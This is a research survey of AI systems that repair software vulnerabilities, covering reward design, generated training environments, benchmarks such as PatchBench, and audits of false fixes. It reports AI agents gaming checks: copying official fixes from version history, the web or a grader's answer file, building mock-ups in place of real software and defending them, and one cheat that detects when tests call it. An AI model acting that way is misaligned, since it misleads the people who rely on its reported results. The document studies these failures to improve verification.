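Yang and colleagues tested the model on projects absent from its training data. Their main measure was CodeBLEU, which, like the reward, combines textual and structural similarity to the human fix. On BigVul, a large collection of past C and C++ fixes, the untrained model scored 24.5% and the model trained by imitation scored 27.6%. Reinforcement learning with BLEU alone raised the score to 32.0%. Using the full reward raised it to 35.1%, and gradually increasing the difficulty raised it to 36.1%. Because CodeBLEU measures much the same thing as the reward, these gains mainly show that the model learned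 to earn more reward, and they do not show how many flaws it repaired.

In a more informative review, four people with experience in software security compared 309 patches with the human fixes on a five-point scale. They rated 58% of SeCuRepair's patches as at least a workable draft, compared with 50% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is long out of date. Only 31 of SeCuRepair's patches (10%) got the top mark, for having exactly the same meaning as the human fix. A workable draft could be an incomplete repair, or one with so many extra checks that it might change what the program does. The reviewers, too, judged similarity to the human fix, because checking correctness would have taken too long.

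The training may still have taught the model more than wording. When Yang and colleagues gave one variable in each function a random name, SeCuRepair's CodeBLEU score fell by 3.4%, while VulMaster's fell by 14.8%. VulMaster is an earlier repair model trained by imitation, and its older base model could explain part of the difference.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Vul-R2*, combined resemblance with a model judge. Their judge has an easier job than the one Yang and colleagues rejected, because it sees the human fix and only has to say whether the new patch solves the problem as well. The reward for a patch is:

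- −2 if the judge says no
- 1 + similarity to the human fix if the judge says yes

The similarity ranges from 0 to 1, and the format of the answer determines a separate reward of 1 or −1. An accepted patch therefore scores at least 3 points more than a rejected one, however different its wording. With BLEU as the measure of similarity, the correct TensorFlow patch would score 1.50 if the judge accepted it. The patch with the reversed comparison would score −2 if the judge rejected it and 1.84 if the judge accepted it.

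Masud and colleagues recommend this kind of design, in which resemblance can refine a verdict on correctness but cannot offset a negative one. The design therefore relies on an accurate judge. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B and also used it as the judge, so the judge may well miss the model's own errors.

Vul-R2 also learned first by imitation, from reasoning written by OpenAI's o3 and solutions to programming-contest problems. It then went through two stages of reinforcement learning with REINFORCE++, an algorithm related to GRPO. In the first stage, the model had to pick the human fix from a list that also contained its own earlier attempts. In the second, it had to write the patch itself.

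Wen and colleagues tested the model on 435 flaws from PrimeVul, another collection of C and C++ fixes. With up to ten candidates per flaw, it reproduced the human fix token for token in 108 cases (24.8%). Imitation alone had produced 97 matches, so reinforcement learning added 11. Without the judge, the total was 101. The imitation data made a much larger difference. A model trained on the bare fixes, without o3's reasoning or the contest problems, matched only 59.

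An exact match leaves little doubt that the model found the maintainers' repair, but the measure counts the same repair written differently as a failure, so the true number of repairs is probably higher than 108. The score may also depend on the model's familiarity with the projects. Yang and colleagues found that earlier models' exact-match scores fell by almost 90% when no project appeared in both the training and test data. PrimeVul splits its data by date, so the same project can appear in both.

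### A reward for helping another model

A model writing a patch needs to see the relevant code, but a large project is too big to fit into a prompt. Team Atlanta's *Teaching LLMs to Retrieve* describes an example from the AIxCC semifinal involving the web server Nginx. A standard coding agent made 20 attempts at a patch, and only five compiled. After the team added two missing type definitions to the prompt, 18 of 20 compiled, without any training. The team then used reinforcement learning to teach a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to find such definitions by itself.

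Each training attempt goes as follows:

1. The small model reads the sanitizer's crash report and names the functions or types it wants to see.
2. A program looks up their definitions and adds them to the prompt.
3. The small model reads the longer prompt and asks for more, for four rounds in all.
4. A larger model, GPT-4.1, receives everything the small model has collected and writes a patch.
5. The outcome of that patch determines most of what the small model can learn from the attempt.

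The reward has two parts. A format reward checks that the requests are well formed and name code symbols correctly. A soundness reward depends on whether GPT-4.1's patch compiles, preserves the program's functions and fixes the flaw. The team gave the model no list of definitions to fetch, so the model had to learn which ones led to working patches.

One of the team's practice flaws shows why this is useful. A modified version of Nginx stores a set of on/off features in 128 bits, and a visitor's request can switch on a feature by number. The program should reject numbers that are too high, but it multiplies the wrong quantities and allows anything up to 1,023. It defines only 64 features, a number set by a constant in another file. Someone who sees only the storage might set the limit to 128, which would prevent the memory error but still allow numbers that match no feature. Team Atlanta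 reports that patches consistently failed unless the small model had fetched this constant.

The team trained with multi-turn GRPO, in which each of the 12 attempts in a group was a whole sequence of requests. Often, one attempt in a group succeeded well before the average reward began to rise, which gave GRPO a success to compare with the failures. On some projects, the reward stayed at zero for long stretches.

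This reward is noisy, since GPT-4.1 can fail with the right information and succeed without it. It is safer in one way than rewarding the patch writer, because the small model cannot write a false fix and so has fewer ways to exploit a weak test. But the small model still gets the reward if GPT-4.1 writes a false fix that the tests miss.

It is unclear how much the training helped. Team Atlanta trained the model on seven flaws and tested three successive versions of it on 18. With their help, GPT-4.1 produced sound patches for 9, 11 and 10 flaws, respectively. The team concludes that reinforcement learning significantly improved the choice of code, but it gives no result for the untrained Llama model. A difference of one or two flaws between versions could also easily be chance. The team trained on one flaw at a time until progress stopped, and found that the model partly forgot what it had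 learned from earlier ones. In the AIxCC final, the agent that used this model repaired a buffer overflow in Wireshark, although GPT-4.1 or a similar model might have done the same with ordinary code search.

### Environments that run the code

A runnable repair task needs a working copy of the vulnerable program, an attack that succeeds against it, and tests of its normal behaviour. An expert takes 5 to 24 hours to prepare one from a CVE entry. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automated the process and reduced the average time to 48 minutes.

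CVE-Factory divides the work among several AI agents. The first collects technical details from the web. The second writes the tests, a reference fix and a task description in the style of a user's bug report. The third builds the software without seeing the tests or the fix, so that it cannot rig the program to produce the expected results. Three more agents then make the parts work together. The system accepts a task only if the vulnerable program passes the functional tests and fails the security test, and the repaired program passes both.

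Luo and colleagues compared the system with experts by having it rebuild 215 CVEs from PATCHEVAL, a benchmark of real flaws in Python, JavaScript and Go. The system's fixes passed the experts' tests in 95% of cases. The researchers then tested it on 554 recent CVEs from a much wider range of software. The system reported 499 successes, but human reviewers confirmed only 312. Luo and colleagues give a success rate of 66.2%, which excludes the CVEs that nobody could have rebuilt. The rate across all 554 is 56%.

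For training, Luo and colleagues rebuilt over 1,000 more CVEs, all as repair tasks. They recorded Claude Opus 4.5 working on the tasks, then trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to imitate about 4,000 of the recordings, without using reinforcement learning.

The supply of CVEs depends on people finding and publishing flaws. In *CyberForge*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) avoid this limit by planting new flaws in sound programs. They took C and C++ projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, and kept the 100 whose tests all passed five times in a row.

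CyberForge plants flaws with two pipelines. The first looks for code that existing fuzzing harnesses can reach and has an agent weaken a single safety check there, for instance by changing a limit by one. The second looks for functions that resemble code with a known CVE, or lets agents explore the project for suitable places. This second pipeline can plant a wider range of flaws, but it fails to produce a usable code change almost three times as often.

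A planted flaw must leave the program able to pass all the project's tests, because real vulnerabilities survive such tests too. It must also have a proof of vulnerability that works on the altered program but not on the original. Out of 16,172 attempts, 1,034 met both conditions, in 80 of the projects. Each of these flaws can serve as a repair task or as an attack task, in which the model has to write the proof. The reported results are for repair.

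Lbath and colleagues collected successful attempts by GPT-5.4-mini and the open model Gemma 4 31B. They then trained Gemma 4 models of three sizes to imitate these attempts, again without reinforcement learning.

In *Feyospace-v1*, W. Li and colleagues (2026) worked on a far larger scale. They started from 343,214 CVE records and removed duplicates and records for which they could not recover the affected software. That left 119,732 candidates, from which they built 69,854 environments. They kept an environment only if its proof of vulnerability worked repeatedly and, where a patched version was available, failed on that version.

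The group packaged all 69,854 as attack tasks that require the model to write a proof of vulnerability. It also built 9,312 capture-the-flag environments, 12,993 based on past Linux kernel flaws and 1,601 for writing full exploits. Of the 164,269 recordings used for training, 28,177 (17%) came from ordinary coding tasks, which include fixing bugs unrelated to security, and the rest came from security and hardware environments.

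| | CVE-Factory | CyberForge | Feyospace-v1, CVE part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of flaws | published CVEs | flaws planted by agents | published CVEs |
| Candidates or attempts | 554 (validation set) | 16,172 | 119,732 |
| Accepted | 312, after human review | 1,034 | 69,854 |
| Accepted per 100 tried | 56 | 6 | 58 |
| Type of task | repair | repair or attack | attack |
| Training method | imitation | imitation | imitation |

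The acceptance rates are not directly comparable. CVE-Factory's rate would be 90 per 100 without the human review, and a single CVE in Feyospace-v1 can produce several environments.

Feyospace-v1's main results are for attack, so they provide little evidence about repair so far. For example, its best model improved from 54.5% to 63.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark for writing proofs of vulnerability. Developers could turn many of its environments into repair tasks, since they already contain a vulnerable program and a working proof, but they would have to add tests of the program's normal behaviour.

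### What the models learned

The next table gives the share of flaws that each model repaired before and after training. SEC-bench has 150 real flaws in C and C++ programs, and LiveCVEBench is Luo and colleagues' own set of 190 recent CVEs. The CyberForge rows are for the models that imitated GPT-5.4-mini.

| Model | Training tasks | SEC-bench | PATCHEVAL | LiveCVEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | CVE-Factory | – | 5.7% → 23.6% | 5.3% → 35.8% |
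| Gemma 4 31B | CyberForge | 58.0% → 72.7% | 12.2% → 14.8% | – |
| Gemma 4 12B | CyberForge | 8.7% → 16.7% | 3.9% → 12.8% | – |
| Gemma 4 E4B | CyberForge | 6.0% → 9.3% | 2.6% → 9.1% | – |

The models also improved on programming languages that their training data did not cover. CyberForge's training vulnerabilities are all in C and C++, yet training on them improved results on PATCHEVAL, which has no vulnerabilities in either language. CVE-Factory's model improved on PHP even when Luo and colleagues trained it only on Python, JavaScript and Go.

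Much of the improvement probably came from learning a way of working. Luo and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-32B on 4,000 recordings of general command-line tasks. It scored 21.7% on LiveCVEBench and 14.6% on PATCHEVAL, improving about half as much as the copy trained on CVE recordings. Before training, the model typically submitted a fix after about 16 steps without testing it. After training on the CVE recordings, it took about 58 steps, explored the code and ran tests.

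Before training, CyberForge's 12B model checked its work after an edit on 21% of SEC-bench tasks, and afterwards it did so on 83%. Its success rate on the tasks where it checked hardly changed, so almost all of its gain came from checking more often. The 31B model already checked its work on 93% of tasks before training. Its success rate on those tasks rose by ten percentage points, which suggests that it became better at repairing vulnerabilities.

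After training on GPT-5.4-mini's recordings, Gemma 4 31B performed at about that model's level, as might be expected from imitation. It came close to GPT-5.4-mini's 74.0% on SEC-bench and scored slightly higher on PATCHEVAL, 14.8% against 13.0%, a difference of only about four flaws. Lbath and colleagues also trained Gemma 4 31B on its own successful attempts, which raised its score from 58.0% to 64.7% on SEC-bench but only from 12.2% to 12.4% on PATCHEVAL.

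This last experiment resembles a single round of reinforcement learning, because the only new information came from a check on the model's own work. It suggests that such a check can help a model improve without a stronger model to copy. Full reinforcement learning would also make failed attempts less likely and repeat the process many times, giving the model more chances to learn whatever the check wrongly accepts. Weaker checks already accept some false fixes. The best CyberForge model's patches stopped the known attack on about 38 PATCHEVAL flaws, but only about 34 of those patches also met the benchmark's stricter standard.

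The amount of data matters too. When Lbath and colleagues trained the 12B model on only 220 of Gemma 4 31B's recordings, its SEC-bench score fell from 8.7% to 3.6%. With 880 recordings, the score reached 16.0%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

### What limits the supply of tasks

Old software is often hard to rebuild. Li and colleagues found that vendors had withdrawn programs, download links had stopped working and whole distribution channels had disappeared. Sometimes the version named in a CVE entry was not vulnerable, or the necessary compilers and libraries were no longer available.

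When a build was difficult, CVE-Factory's agents sometimes made a mock-up instead of using the real software. Of the 187 tasks that human reviewers rejected, 94 contained a mock-up. The real source was inaccessible in 42 of those cases, but in the other 52 the agents had taken a shortcut. One agent chose a mock-up because it considered the program too complex, and later agents worked from that decision. The agent responsible for catching mock-ups sometimes defended them.

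Luo and colleagues then tried a separate model as a judge. The first version wrongly accepted 16 of 70 cases, mostly because of the agents' excuses. After they instructed the judge to ignore those excuses and gave it detailed criteria, it agreed with human reviewers on all 500 CVEs.

The main bottleneck in planting flaws is producing working proofs of vulnerability. In both CyberForge pipelines, attempts most often failed because the proof never triggered the flaw. In the pipeline that does not depend on existing harnesses, a simple agent produced altered code that compiled and passed the tests in 68% of attempts, but never a valid flaw with a proof. Analysing how an attacker's input could reach the flaw, and retrying after failures, raised the yield to 7.5%. Producing repair tasks therefore depends heavily on how well the agents can attack.

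Good tests are hard to get even when the build and the proof work. CyberForge designs its planted flaws to pass all the project's existing tests, so those tests can show that a patch broke something but not that it repaired the flaw. CVE-Factory's agents write new tests, and another agent rated 74% of them as at least as good as the experts' tests for the same CVEs. Some of the tests that human reviewers rejected only searched the source code for certain text instead of running an attack.

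Luo and colleagues found that some other tests, including some of the experts', required the behaviour of the particular fix their writer had in mind, even when the flaw had several valid repairs. Used as a reward, such a test would fail a correct alternative, much as SeCuRepair's similarity score marks down a correct patch that is written differently.

A model can also pass good tests by cheating, for example by finding the official fix in the project's version history or tampering with the scoring program. Li and colleagues had a language model audit their recordings for cheating and unsupported claims. The audit rejected 6% of the successful attempts and sent another 9% for further review. Only the strongest model available gave reliable verdicts, so the audits cost much more than the attempts. A developer who trains a model by imitation pays for one audit per recording and can reuse the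 result. Reinforcement learning produces new attempts throughout training, and auditing each one to the same standard would multiply that cost.

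## Patches that stop the crash but leave the flaw

A verifier that only replays the original proof of vulnerability gives a reward whenever the known crash stops. By 2026 the best coding agents could earn that reward almost every time. SEC-bench, for example, tests each patch with a single proof. On a version with 300 C and C++ repair tasks, OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% with a budget of $5 per task. Shen and colleagues, who ran this evaluation, doubted that Codex had repaired so many flaws, so they built PatchBench, the source of the earlier mruby example, to check.

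### Why 97.3% was suspicious

SEC-bench uses public flaws with public fixes, so a model may have seen the answers in training. To check for this, Shen and colleagues compared the agents' patches with the maintainers' using DiffBLEU, an adaptation of CodeBLEU for code changes. DiffBLEU separates added lines from removed ones, ignores comments and message wording, and also compares the control flow and data flow around the change. The researchers treated a score above 0.75 as a sign of memorisation.

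On average, 25% of the patches from three agents were above that threshold, compared with 11% when the same models received only the relevant code and had no tools. Shen and colleagues suggest that an agent gathers better context, which helps the model recall the fix. An agent could also have looked up the fix, since Le and colleagues' survey of 13 benchmarks and datasets found that SEC-bench leaves the project's full version history in the workspace and allows outgoing network connections. Some of the matching patches may have been written independently, because a missing bounds check often has one obvious repair.

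The location of the patches was also suspicious. A sanitizer's report includes the crash stack, the chain of functions that were running when the program stopped. Codex changed a function on that stack in 81% of its patches. In 92 tasks the maintainers had fixed the flaw outside the stack, but 64% of Codex's patches for those tasks still changed a function on the stack and passed. Such a patch can be correct, but often it only blocks the path that the known input takes.

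### How PatchBench works

Shen and colleagues started from ARVO, a collection of reproducible flaws in open-source C and C++ projects. They kept only flaws that the maintainers had fixed in code outside the crash stack, so that an agent could not find where to make the fix just by reading the crash report.

They then moved each flaw into newer code. They reversed the maintainers' fix to get a code change that reintroduces the flaw. They searched the project's history for the newest version in which this change still applied, the proof caused the same crash and the original fix still stopped it. They then rewrote the surrounding code without changing its behaviour, for instance by renaming variables, restructuring loops and moving a condition into a new function, so that a memorised fix would no longer fit. On the finished benchmark, at most 1.4% of the patches from the agents they checked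 were above the memorisation threshold.

The researchers also checked every reference fix by hand, because maintainers' commits can be wrong or mislabelled. For example, ARVO lists one commit in the graphics library Skia as the fix for a buffer overflow, but the commit only changed how the fuzzer's input was read. The old proof of concept stopped working, while the overflow remained. The researchers discarded such tasks and removed unrelated changes from other fixes. PatchBench has 213 tasks from 32 projects, covering 16 CWE types.

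For each task, two fuzzers ran for ten minutes each and produced two sets of inputs. The crashing inputs crash the vulnerable program but not the program with the reference fix. The benign inputs crash neither. An agent solves a task only if its patch meets four conditions:

- No crashing input triggers the sanitizer.
- No benign input triggers the sanitizer.
- The final output on benign inputs matches the output of the program with the reference fix.
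- The patched program passes every unit test that the reference version passes.

### What a crash-only reward would pay for

The table shows the share of tasks on which each agent stopped the known crash, the share on which it stopped all the crashing inputs, and the share it solved. OpenHands is an open-source agent that can run different models. The last column shows the share of crash-stopping patches that did not solve the task. If a verifier checked only whether the crash stopped, this share of its rewards would go to false fixes.

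| Agent | Known crash | All crashing inputs | Solved | Rewards for false fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% | 39% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% | 41% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% | 42% |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% | 47% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 47.9% | 48% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% | 43% |
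| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% | 41% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% | 56% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 38.0% | 56% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 31.5% | 45% |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% | 36% |
| Average | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% | 45% |

On average, then, about 45% of the rewards, or (83.1 − 45.3) / 83.1, would go to false fixes. Roughly 21% of all rewards would go to patches that leave the program crashing on another input, and about 25% to patches that stop every crash the fuzzers found but change what the program does.

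The crash-only check gets less reliable as models get better at stopping crashes. Gupta and Joshi's rating J, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a useless one, can measure this if we treat the results of PatchBench's full set of checks as correct. Replay accepts 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failed attempts, which gives it a J of 0.62, but it accepts 93% of Codex's, which lowers J to 0.07. Testing all the crashing inputs raises J for Codex's patches to about 0.45, and the patches still wrongly accepted are ones that change the program's behaviour.

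A crash-only reward would also give a strong model little to learn from. If Codex had the same 97.2% chance of stopping the crash on every task, all eight attempts would pass in about 80% of GRPO groups, and those groups would produce no training signal.

These rates apply to a difficult kind of flaw, since PatchBench only includes tasks in which the place to repair is outside the crash stack. The checks also accept some incomplete patches. Shen and colleagues reviewed accepted patches by hand and found that 7.1% of Codex's and 6.8% of Atlantis's left the root cause partly unrepaired. Excluding those patches would lower Codex's score from 59% to about 55%.

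Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task improved Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%, a level it had reached by $15. All 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks.

### How the contest systems fared

The top three systems from DARPA's contest finished in the same order on PatchBench as in the contest, but all three did worse than the leading general agents. The comparison is fairly direct for Buttercup and RoboDuck because both ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 58% to 59% of tasks in Codex and OpenHands. Atlantis used both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and its four parallel parts could spend $20 per task.

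Shen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to software designed around older models. One of Atlantis's repair agents can change only one function, and another rewrites the entire patch from a fixed template on every attempt. These limits made up for poor planning in earlier models, but they hinder a model that can explore a codebase by itself. Buttercup's search component failed to find the relevant code in 23.5% of tasks, and the system then produced no patch. RoboDuck lets the model give up when it is not confident, which may be one reason RoboDuck had both the lowest score and the lowest share of false fixes.

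General agents have also become better at repairing the contest's own flaws. In Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), the best combinations of agent and model correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 planted flaws, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier manual review. About 80% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were correct, up from about 62%. Team Atlanta ran each combination only once because people had to review the patches.

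### What the false fixes look like

Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the known crash but failed PatchBench's other checks. In 41 of them, it added a guard near the crash, such as a bounds check or an early return. In the chemistry library RDKit, for example, it enlarged one array just before the overflow, but other crashing inputs carried the same malformed values into different arrays.

Some patches removed the memory error but kept or introduced wrong behaviour. A loop in assimp, a library for loading 3D models, skipped certain faces of a shape without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the number of faces in the result.

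Agents also deleted code. This is sometimes a reasonable repair, such as removing the second release of memory to fix a double free. But in nDPI, which identifies types of network traffic, Buttercup stopped an overflow by deleting the whole block that extracts information about encrypted connections. Less often, an agent added a check so broad that it rejected valid input.

Every agent had instructions to repair the root cause. But the command for testing patches only replayed the known proof of concept, so the agents received the same weak feedback that a crash-only reward would give.

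The comparison of outputs caught errors that the other checks missed. Without it, the average score would have been 8.1 points higher. Shen and colleagues read all 18 Codex patches that only this comparison had rejected, and every one was wrong. They suggest comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one when a flaw is new and has no reference fix yet, although a correct patch is sometimes meant to change the output.

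Another option is to attack each patch after writing it. In 41% of the runs in *P2Patch* (2026), the repair system wrote a patch that blocked the original proof, but a new input then got past the patch and triggered the same vulnerability. A system that stopped after blocking the original proof would have accepted those patches.

### Testing against the maintainers' intentions

Le and colleagues at Northwestern University used developers' tests as their standard. They collected 112 past bugs (25 in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust) from 84 projects, keeping only bugs whose fix came with such a test. They put each patch through four stages: a build, ten replays of the proof, the old regression tests, and those tests again with the developer's test added.

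The PHP bug mentioned earlier shows why the fourth stage matters. The function `range()` returns a list of values between two endpoints, and it handles text endpoints differently from numeric ones. PHP represents each type by a number, which is 5 for a decimal number, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. If at least one endpoint had a code of 6 or more, the function used this condition to decide whether to treat the endpoints as numbers:

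```c
start_type + end_type < 2 * IS_STRING
```

The type codes of two strings add up to 12, so the condition is false and the function reads both endpoints as strings. The codes of a decimal number and an array also add up to 12, so for `range(9.9, [])` the function tried to read a number as a string and crashed.

The maintainers' patch replaces the sum with a direct check of the types. The defensive patch leaves the sum in place and raises an error just before the function reads a value that is not a string. A reward based on the first three stages would be 1 for both patches. Only the developer's test shows that the defensive patch rejects calls that PHP allows.

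Le and colleagues ran three Claude models in the same agent:

| Model | Known crash stopped | Regression tests passed | Developer's test passed | Crash-stopping patches that failed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33% |

Regression tests hardly separated good patches from bad ones. Almost every patch passed them, including most of those that failed the developer's test.

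Le and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that models are improving much faster at stopping crashes than at satisfying maintainers. From the oldest model to the newest, the crash score rose by 12.5 points and the developer's-test score by 16.9. The gap is still large, but it narrowed with the newest model, and stronger models have come out since.

The 33% in the last column probably overstates the share of patches that leave a security flaw, because a safe patch can also fail a developer's test. Le and colleagues therefore treat the score on developers' tests as a lower bound on patch quality.

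### How the set-up changes the score

Le and colleagues also found that telling an agent using Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test the project raised the share of C and C++ crashes it stopped from 72% to 92%. C and C++ projects use many different build systems, and an agent must build the program to test its patch. The effect was small in Rust and slightly negative in Go, where nearly every project uses the same commands, so the overall gain was only 3.6 points. The 20-point gain in C and C++ amounts to just five of 25 bugs, in a single run.

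In the Go tasks, the proof of vulnerability is a short, readable program. Seeing it helped the agent stop 59 of the 62 crashes instead of 43, but the number of patches that passed the developer's test rose only from 26 to 30. The share of crash-stopping patches that failed this test therefore grew from about 40% to 49%, which suggests keeping some of the proofs hidden from the model during training. In C and C++, where the proof is usually an unreadable binary file, showing it made no difference to either score.

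Agents can also find the answer itself. Le and colleagues describe three cases in which Claude Code did so:

- **Web search.** While working on a bug in a Go compression package, the agent spent its first four tool calls after reading the bug description on web pages, and the last of these contained the official fix.
- **Version history.** The description of a bug in an HTML sanitizer mentioned that an earlier bug had returned. The agent searched the project's history for the earlier fix, found the same code change there and copied it almost line for line.
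- **An answer file.** In an early version of the test set-up, the agent could read the folder that held the grader's files. Its patch for a PHP bug was textually identical to the official one.

A good developer would look through the history of a recurring bug, so telling an agent not to cheat may not stop it from doing the same. Le and colleagues instead replace the project's history with a single commit and keep the grader's files out of the agent's container. They also turn off the web tools, but warn that an agent with a command line can still download the fix unless the container's network is closed. None of the benchmarks they surveyed blocks access at the network level.

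These patches are correct, so even a perfect check of the code would reward them. The model would then learn to look for answers. Other faults in the set-up cause good work to be marked as a failure. In one case, an agent repaired a flaw in the web framework Fiber and added tests to the same file that the developer's test modifies. The grader could not merge the two versions and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of the bugs in a full run until Le and colleagues made the grader restore the original test files first.

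### Wrong fixes in existing training data

False fixes also appear in data that developers use to train general coding agents. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) first measured how easily a model can get a wrong patch past the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real, mostly non-security bug reports and feature requests for Python projects.

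An attacking model received the bug report, the tests and part of the correct fix, and tried to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the correct fix on the same few inputs, and counted the task as hackable if the two behaved differently.

The first version of the audit, in June 2026, found that Claude Sonnet 4 could hack 28.6% of the tasks. Running the patches reduced this to 22.4%, because the supposed cheat was the correct fix on three of the 14 tasks first counted as hackable. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack 57.8% of the tasks when shown part of the fix, and 32.0% without it. Some of the differences between the cheats and the correct fixes may be harmless. Counting only differences that appear on an input described in the bug report, the rates are 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 with part of the fix. One cheat inspected the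 call stack and behaved differently if a test had called it.

Models that are not trying to cheat produce fewer wrong patches. Rajan examined 873 of the recorded attempts used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, by imitation. Its developers had kept these recordings because the patches passed the tests. However, 19.4% of the patches behaved differently from the correct fix on an input described in the bug report. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of all the patches to be wrong and most of the other differences to be harmless. Using the same method, the audit found 5.4% of patches to be wrong in another training set, R2E-Gym, and a similar audit of Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces found 2.3%. No person checked these judgements, and a second reviewing model's judgements raised the 6.9% figure to as much as 10.5%.

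A few of the wrong patches weakened security, although the tasks were ordinary coding work. One removed the HTTPS and signature checks from a service that issues login tokens. Another sent a cookie to every subdomain of a website, even though the setting was supposed to prevent that.

Reinforcement learning could raise the share of wrong patches from the lower rates towards the higher ones, because it makes any successful cheat more common. There is little direct evidence of how much damage this does. Rajan makes no claim about it and cites one GRPO experiment on short programming exercises, in which leaky tests changed the results on unseen problems by only 0.20 points.

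Having a model write more tests could help catch flawed patches, but those tests can also reject correct ones. When Rajan ran 105 model-written tests on the correct fix, 65 (61.9%) failed. Some imported code from the wrong place, and others checked for the opposite of the documented behaviour. If a reward required passing such a test, every correct patch would score 0.

Using a model as a judge did not solve the problem. The model had to predict whether a new test would block a particular cheat, and it was right in 31 of the 61 cases that could be checked by running the code. In one run, it classified seven of eight hackable tasks as secured by new tests, but running the tests confirmed this for only one.

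Rajan therefore keeps a new test only if the correct fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it. With this rule, models produced usable tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B. Each test blocks a known wrong patch, but a different wrong patch may still pass. Engineers had already spent 404 hours repairing SWE-bench Pro V2, and Sonnet 5.5 still hacked 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One of the hacked tasks was to add an option that rejects untrusted arguments, and the patch rejected only the two arguments that the tests used.

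### How often an accepted patch is wrong

| Study | What the patches had passed | What then showed them to be wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, 11 agents | replay of one proof | more inputs, output comparison, unit tests | 45% |
| *P2Patch* | replay of one proof | a new attack on the same flaw | 41% of runs |
| Le and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | replay of one proof | developer's test | 33% |
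| Team Atlanta, best agents | build, proofs, functional tests | human review | about 20% |
| Rajan, SWE-agent-LM-32B's data | tests for ordinary bugs | differences in behaviour, judged by a model | 7% |

The rates are highest where patches had only to stop one known attack. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from the check, because the studies also used different flaws and models. Shen and colleagues chose flaws that are hard to locate, while many of the bugs in Rajan's sample are small errors planted by a program. All the security studies in the table also tell the agent which flaw to repair, which makes the work easier than in CWE-bench, where the agent isn't told.

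None of the five studies measures how often human developers would get the same repairs wrong. In the survey cited earlier, about 12% of security patches were defective, and *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) describes several such cases. The first patch for CVE-2018-7191, a flaw in Linux, added a check on device names but introduced a new vulnerability, which a later patch fixed. Because maintainers also make mistakes, an error rate of 20% is less alarming than it would otherwise be, but 45% is still far worse than the survey's 12%.

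### The dispute over 1Password's study

In August 2026, the password manager company 1Password published a much bleaker result. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities that had become public between March and May, in software including the Linux kernel, Google Chrome and the mail server Exim. The researchers chose flaws recent enough that the fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data, and complex enough that each official fix changed several files, functions or code paths.

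Each model made 540 attempts per flaw, covering nine prompts and three ways of working, with 20 attempts for each combination. Some prompts contained wrong information about the cause or the repair, to imitate a mistaken developer or tool. Of the 6,480 patches, the researchers excluded 400 because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these results for the rest:

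- 26.0% repaired the flaw and did no other harm.
- 20.1% repaired the flaw but wrongly changed what the program does.
- 53.9% left the flaw in place, introduced a new one, or both.

More than a third of the patches that counted as repairs were also fragile. In Spring AI, a Java framework, an attacker could send text that the program evaluated as code. The models often disabled certain characters in the text, which blocked the known attack. A proper repair replaces the evaluator with a restricted one, so no wording of the attack can work.

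Trail of Bits replied on 15 September with a blog post titled "1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading" (cited in Hussain, 2026, *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*). According to Wheeler's summary in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, Trail of Bits objected that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work, and that the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. By its count, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit, excluding cases where the model appeared to have used the official fix.

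Both companies had an interest in the outcome. 1Password was using the study to introduce a new research team. Trail of Bits runs Patch the Planet, a programme with OpenAI in which its engineers use AI to find flaws and then help maintainers repair them. The programme covered 19 projects in its first week, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Mierczuk and colleagues criticise two of the programme's patches. Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, says all three of the study's authors came to 1Password from there.

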